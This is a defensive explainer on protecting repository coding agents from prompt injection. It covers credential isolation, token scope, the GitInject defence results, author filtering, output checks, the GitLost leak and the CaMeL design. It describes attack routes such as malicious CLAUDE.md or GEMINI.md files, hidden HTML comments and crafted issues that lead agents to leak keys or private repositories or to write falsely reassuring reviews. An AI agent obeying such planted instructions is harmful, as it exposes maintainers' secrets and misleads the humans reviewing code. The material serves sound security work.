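A workflow is harder to isolate because the agent needs a key to reach its model. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a solution in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents in response to repository events. The agent runs in a container that holds no credentials, and its requests to the model go through a separate proxy program that adds the key. Another program holds the GitHub token and reads issues and files for the agent. A firewall limits which sites the agent can contact.

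When keys are kept in other containers, an agent hijacked by prompt injection can search its own container thoroughly and find none. This addresses the mistake in Copilot, Claude Code Action and Gemini CLI, where the programs the agent started had no credentials but a neighbouring process still did.

The isolation isn't complete, because coding agents need compilers, scripts and other tools that earlier steps installed on the runner. Copying them all into the container would mean repeating the setup and opening the firewall to more sites. GitHub instead gives the agent a read-only view of the runner's files and covers selected folders with empty ones. A deployer who keeps a credential in an unusual place should check that the agent can't read it.

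A firewall also leaves every approved site as a possible way out, as GitHub itself was in Guan's attack on Copilot.

### Smaller tokens, and the vendors' own examples

GitHub's standard step for fetching code leaves the job's token on disk by default, so that later steps can use Git without logging in again. Adding `persist-credentials: false` prevents this. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it as the first precaution for any project that uses this step, with or without an agent, because it takes only one line and had no drawbacks in their tests.

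Most of the vendors' published examples didn't include that line when Isbarov and colleagues tested them:

| Published example | GitHub token left on disk? | Commands the agent may run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, reviewing pull requests | Yes | Viewing and commenting on pull requests |
| Claude, sorting issues | Yes | Unrestricted |
| Codex, reviewing pull requests | Yes | Whatever its default sandbox allows |
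| Gemini, general assistant | No | Five commands for printing and searching text |
| Cline, general assistant | Yes | Unrestricted |

The companies may have changed their examples since then, but a project that copied an old example keeps the old settings until somebody edits its workflow file.

Limiting an agent to commands that only read files does little to protect secrets in those files. Google's example was the most cautious of the five, but attackers could still steal a credential by adding a GEMINI.md file. The agent needed only a text-search command to find the credential elsewhere on the runner.

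A token's permissions determine what a thief can do with it. An agent that labels issues has to read issues and add labels, but as Nakibly and Babo point out, it doesn't need a token that can push code, edit workflows or merge pull requests. Microsoft also advises using a separate key for each workflow and environment, so that one stolen key exposes less. Separate keys also make monitoring easier, because if the key for sorting issues is used from a new address or for an unfamiliar service, the owner knows which workflow to investigate.

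### Instruction files from a branch under review

A reviewing agent should take its instructions from the project's main branch and treat an outsider's CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md as part of the change under review. But many workflows fetch the proposed version of the whole project, and the agent then loads the instruction files in it.

Isbarov and colleagues suggest deleting all Markdown files from that copy before the agent starts, or rejecting pull requests that change CLAUDE.md. Either measure stops the attack they tested, but also hinders honest contributors who are improving the documentation or the project's guidance for agents.

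Neither covers every kind of instruction file. Gemini CLI also loads custom commands from TOML files, and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test attacks through these routes, but a filter that only checks for Markdown files would miss them. A complete version of this defence excludes every file that could configure the agent. Vendors add new kinds of these files over time, so a project's list can become outdated.

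A reviewer could instead work in a copy of the main branch and receive the proposed change as text. The model would then see a malicious CLAUDE.md as part of a stranger's contribution, and most of the models in GitInject resisted instructions in a pull request's description much better than in a loaded file. GitInject didn't test this defence. It would also prevent the agent from running the changed project's tests.

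### How well the defences worked in GitInject

Isbarov and colleagues repeated nine of their attacks under each defence. They left out two attacks that arrive through issues, because the defences apply to pull requests. To measure how much the defences interfered with legitimate work, they also gave the agents five harmless jobs, such as finding a vulnerability, checking a security fix and noticing outdated documentation. They ran each attack and job five times.

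| Defence | Attacks remaining (of 9) | Benign tasks kept (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Don't leave the GitHub token on disk | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files | 3 | 4 |
| Accept only trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| Advisory-only permissions | 9 | 4 |
| First three defences together | 2 | 4 |
| First three plus trusted authors only | 0 | 3 |

Keeping the token off the disk stopped three thefts but didn't protect the Gemini key, which was in another process's memory. Restricting the agent's tools stopped the thefts that needed shell commands, including the theft of the Gemini key, but it also prevented the agent from doing one benign task that required a shell. The tool restriction didn't stop the four attacks that made a reviewer overlook a flaw, because an agent can leave something out of a review without using any tools.

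Isbarov and colleagues recommend combining the first three defences as a baseline for projects that want automatic reviews of outside contributions. Two attacks still get through. One uses the pull request's description to persuade the reviewer, and the other uses a very long description to run up the owner's bill. A project could block oversized descriptions before calling the model, but it would have to write that check itself and would reject some long, legitimate pull requests.

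Advisory-only permissions let the agent comment on a change but not merge it. All nine attacks still succeeded because none of them needs the agent to merge anything. The attacker wants a stolen credential, a misleading review or a large bill, and gets it before anyone decides whether to merge. This result slightly understates the value of the defence, which does prevent an agent from merging malicious code with no human involved. But the maintainer who makes the final decision may have just read a false assurance that the code is safe.

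All nine attacks came from accounts outside the trusted list, so the author filter kept the agent from processing any of them. The filter doesn't make the agent harder to mislead, and it wouldn't stop an attack from a maintainer's stolen account or a malicious instruction file merged earlier.

With the filter, the agent loses one of the five benign tasks in the table, and the loss would probably be greater for many projects. A maintainer who installed the agent to help with strangers' pull requests would lose that help entirely. Because the table covers only nine attacks and five tasks, it is better evidence of which defence stops which kind of attack than of how large the benefits would be elsewhere.

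### Letting a maintainer decide

A project can keep automatic reviews for trusted authors and have a maintainer approve each run for everyone else. Isbarov and colleagues don't score this arrangement because the result depends on the maintainer's decision. To decide well, the maintainer has to know what to check. She should look for changes to workflows, agent configuration, instruction files and anything that runs during installation or testing, and read the raw text of the description, which may contain hidden comments. This takes a few minutes, much less than a full review, and the agent can then help with the rest.

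A reviewer's approval should cover only the version she read, not any commits the contributor adds afterwards. The same applies to an issue that its author can still edit after she reads it.

### Filtering by author

GitHub Agentic Workflows has a finer version of the author filter. It assigns each issue, comment and pull request a level of trust and withholds anything below the minimum the workflow's author has set, according to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*.

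| Level | Content that qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content from contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | Content from users with no history in the project |
| Blocked | Content from users the project has blocked |

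GitHub Next recommends "merged" for agents that review or restructure code, "approved" for those that update documentation, and "unapproved" for those that sort issues. The level recommended for code review excludes outsiders' pull requests, so a project that wants an agent to review them has to choose a lower level and rely on other protections.

A minimum of "unapproved" would probably have hidden most of the attacks in Nakibly and Babo's census from an agent that sorts issues, because those attacks came from accounts with no tie to the project. But it would also hide every new user's first bug report, and handling those reports is much of the agent's job.

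Maintainers can make exceptions by listing trusted users and bots, adding a label that approves one issue, or setting up the workflow so that a thumbs-up from a maintainer also approves it. A thumbs-down overrides these exceptions, and a block overrides everything. GitHub records each item it withholds, so a project can start with a strict setting and relax it if the agent misses useful reports.

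The thumbs-up is convenient, but a maintainer usually gives one based on the text she can see. If the comment also contains hidden instructions, she may increase the agent's trust in them without knowing they exist. A separate approval label is safer if everyone on the project agrees to check the raw text before adding it.

GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter fails if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, because the attacker's comments then count as approved. A trusted bot may also relay a stranger's words, as the Discord game bot did with its players' requests, so projects should be careful about which bots they put on the trusted list.

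### Whether to remove all hidden text

Removing hidden text is the simplest defence against instructions that people can't see. When Nakibly and Babo removed the HTML comments from the attacks they replayed, none of the attacks still worked on GPT-5.6 Luna.

Stripping is less effective than this result suggests. In issues and pull requests, the census search covered only instructions in HTML comments, so deleting the comments was bound to remove nearly all of every attack. The replay confirms that no other part of those items caused the harmful actions, but it provides no evidence about visible instructions, such as the issue title that Khan used against Cline, or about text hidden by other means.

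Stripping hidden messages also removes those that projects write for their own agents, a harm that a test of attacks can't measure. Without these messages, two agents could start work on the same issue, or a reviewer could lose its instructions about language and format. Nakibly and Babo therefore prefer to filter by author, removing what outsiders hide and keeping what the project's members and bots write.

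Their counts suggest that this works well if "outsider" means an account with no tie to the project, since such accounts wrote most of the attacks but very few of the harmless messages. If the filter also removed hidden text from past contributors, it would remove another 630 harmless messages but no more attacks. A project has little reason to be that strict unless a patient attacker has targeted it.

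Six attacks came from people with authority over the repository. For these, the right policy depends on whose agent is reading. A maintainer's agent can trust the project's members, but the owner of a week-old repository is a stranger to a visitor, so a filter that trusts the owner would let the attack through to the visitor's agent.

A visitor's agent might as well ignore all hidden text, since it takes no part in the project's internal coordination and so loses very little. The user in the CSV example could have her agent strip hidden comments from the fork's README before reading it, and report any that seemed to address an AI. Such comments are worth reporting because there is little reason to hide messages to agents in an ordinary README.

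Filtering doesn't stop forged markers, where an outsider openly copies the format of a project's own approval message. Nakibly and Babo advise agents and scripts to check who wrote a marker before acting on it. For anything that grants permission, they prefer a label or status check that only maintainers can set. They also warn against letting a model's verdict open a security gate by itself, since an attacker who can influence the model can influence the verdict.

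### Holding back what the agent writes

An agent without secrets can still post spam or propose a malicious change. GitHub Agentic Workflows therefore doesn't let the agent write to GitHub directly. The agent can read the repository and put its proposed comments, issues or pull requests in a queue. After it finishes, separate software checks the queue and carries out what passes.

According to GitHub, the workflow's author specifies which kinds of changes the agent may make and how many, such as at most three pull requests per run. The software blocks everything else, removes secrets and can remove web addresses. These checks follow fixed rules, so a prompt injection can't change what they allow.

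GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a further check for signs of injection, leaked secrets and malicious code before the system applies any changes. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* adds that workflows triggered by pull requests do not run on pull requests from forks unless the project's settings allow it.

This design prevents many of the attacks that worked on earlier agents. An injected agent can't push code if the author only allowed comments, and it can't publish a key it never had. But the checks are much better at controlling the form of an action than its meaning. A comment that wrongly calls a change safe contains no secret or suspicious address, so it is still permitted, as is a comment that quotes a private document.

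### GitLost

In July 2026 the security company Noma Security disclosed an attack of this last kind, using a flaw it called GitLost. The attacker only had to post one crafted issue in an organisation's public repository, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). The agent then read data from a private repository. *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* explains that the agent posted this data in a public repository of the same organisation.

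SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* describes the attacker as unauthenticated. Filing an issue requires a GitHub account, so this presumably means the attacker needed no access to the organisation. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that the workflow started when someone assigned an issue. Assigning issues normally requires some authority over the project, but it is routine work and doesn't replace checking the issue's raw text.

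GitHub's main protections didn't address this problem. The agent could already read the private repository without stealing a credential, and the workflow let it post comments, so it didn't need an outside server. Secret filters detect things like keys and tokens, which ordinary private text may not contain.

The formal model behind GitHub's filtering could have stopped the leak. It gives every agent and every piece of data two sets of tags. The secrecy tags record which restricted sources the data came from, and the integrity tags record how far the system can trust it. The rules for secrecy are:

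- to read: the data's secrecy tags ⊆ the agent's secrecy tags
- to write: the agent's secrecy tags ⊆ the destination's secrecy tags

The symbol ⊆ means that every tag in the first set is also in the second. An agent cleared to read a private repository carries that repository's tag. A public comment thread carries no secrecy tags, so the second rule would forbid the agent to write there, even if text in the issue had led it to try.

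GitHub Next acknowledges that GitHub Agentic Workflows only tracks secrecy tags for now and doesn't enforce them, so its filtering "cannot prevent leaks across repos". With enforcement, an agent that consults a private design document while answering a public question would be unable to post its answer, even if the answer revealed nothing private.

Reports disagree about who was at fault. SecurityWeek calls GitLost a critical vulnerability, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) calls the workflow misconfigured. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the researchers think no code change can fix it.

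Both descriptions are partly right. GitHub's ordinary job token works only in the workflow's own repository, so somebody had probably given this agent a broader one. An agent that answers public issues rarely needs to read private code, and GitHub has a setting that limits its access to named repositories. That setting would have prevented the leak even if the model had followed every instruction in the issue. But GitHub could easily recognise the combination of public input, private data and public output from a workflow's settings, and refuse it by default or at least show a warning.

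The danger was also well known. In May 2025 Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, described how Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner had used a public issue to make an agent reveal private information through GitHub's own connector. In the issue, they complained that the project's author wasn't recognized enough and asked the agent to read the README files of all the author's repositories and write about them. Because the request read like a friendly suggestion, a filter for suspicious wording could have done little to stop it.

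### The Rule of Two

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" turns this lesson into a limit on how people configure agents. As Microsoft states it, a workflow with an agent should never combine all three of these abilities:

- processing untrusted input, such as issues and pull requests
- access to secrets or sensitive systems
- changing something or communicating with the outside

The rule resembles Willison's trifecta, but the rule's third item also covers changes that don't leak data, such as merging code or deleting a branch. The agent in GitLost had all three abilities. Its owner could have limited it to issues from members, removed its access to private repositories, or sent its answers to a maintainer instead of posting them. Removing the private access would probably have been the least disruptive, because the agent could still have answered the public.

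The fork is untrusted input, and the CSV user's agent has to change files to be useful, so she needs to remove its access to anything sensitive by running it in the container.

The rule's drawback is that some useful agents break it. An agent that reads a customer's bug report, checks the private server logs and posts a reply needs all three abilities. Its owner would have to split the job or have a person approve the reply before the agent posts it, and that person needs enough time to read it.

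Splitting the job between two agents can also defeat the rule's purpose. If one agent summarizes strangers' issues and a second agent with credentials acts on the summary, each may satisfy the rule while the pair does not, because an instruction in an issue could carry over into the summary. Cline's two workflows were also separate, but they shared a cache, which was enough to connect a public issue to the publishing credentials.

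The rule also does not make the remaining two abilities safe, because an outsider can still get an agent that holds no secrets to produce a false label.

### Separating control from data

A stricter approach is to stop untrusted text from influencing which actions the agent takes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind. It uses two language models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps needed. The second extracts information from the untrusted text but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the values against a security policy before every action.

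Suppose a maintainer asks such a system to label an issue as a bug or a feature request. The first model writes a program that fetches the issue, gets one of the two labels from the second model and applies it. If an instruction hidden in the issue says to print the project's credentials, it can't add that step to the program and can at most make the second model choose the wrong label.

This is a much stronger guarantee than a model's tendency to refuse, because it still holds when the second model is completely misled. But in the revised paper, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo simulator, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Developers also have to write the security policies, and policies that are too strict will interrupt users with questions.

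The design fits exploration of a codebase less well. An agent that fixes a failing test can't plan all its steps in advance, because it has to read the error message to decide which file to open next, and the repository's code produced that message. The agent can't do much debugging unless this untrusted text can influence its next step, and allowing that removes some of the protection.

CaMeL also can't make malicious code safe to run. When the user asks for the tests, running them is a legitimate step in the program, and a malicious test file will then do whatever the machine allows. A maintainer could use a design like this to sort issues, where the possible actions are few and known in advance, but the CSV user would still need the container.
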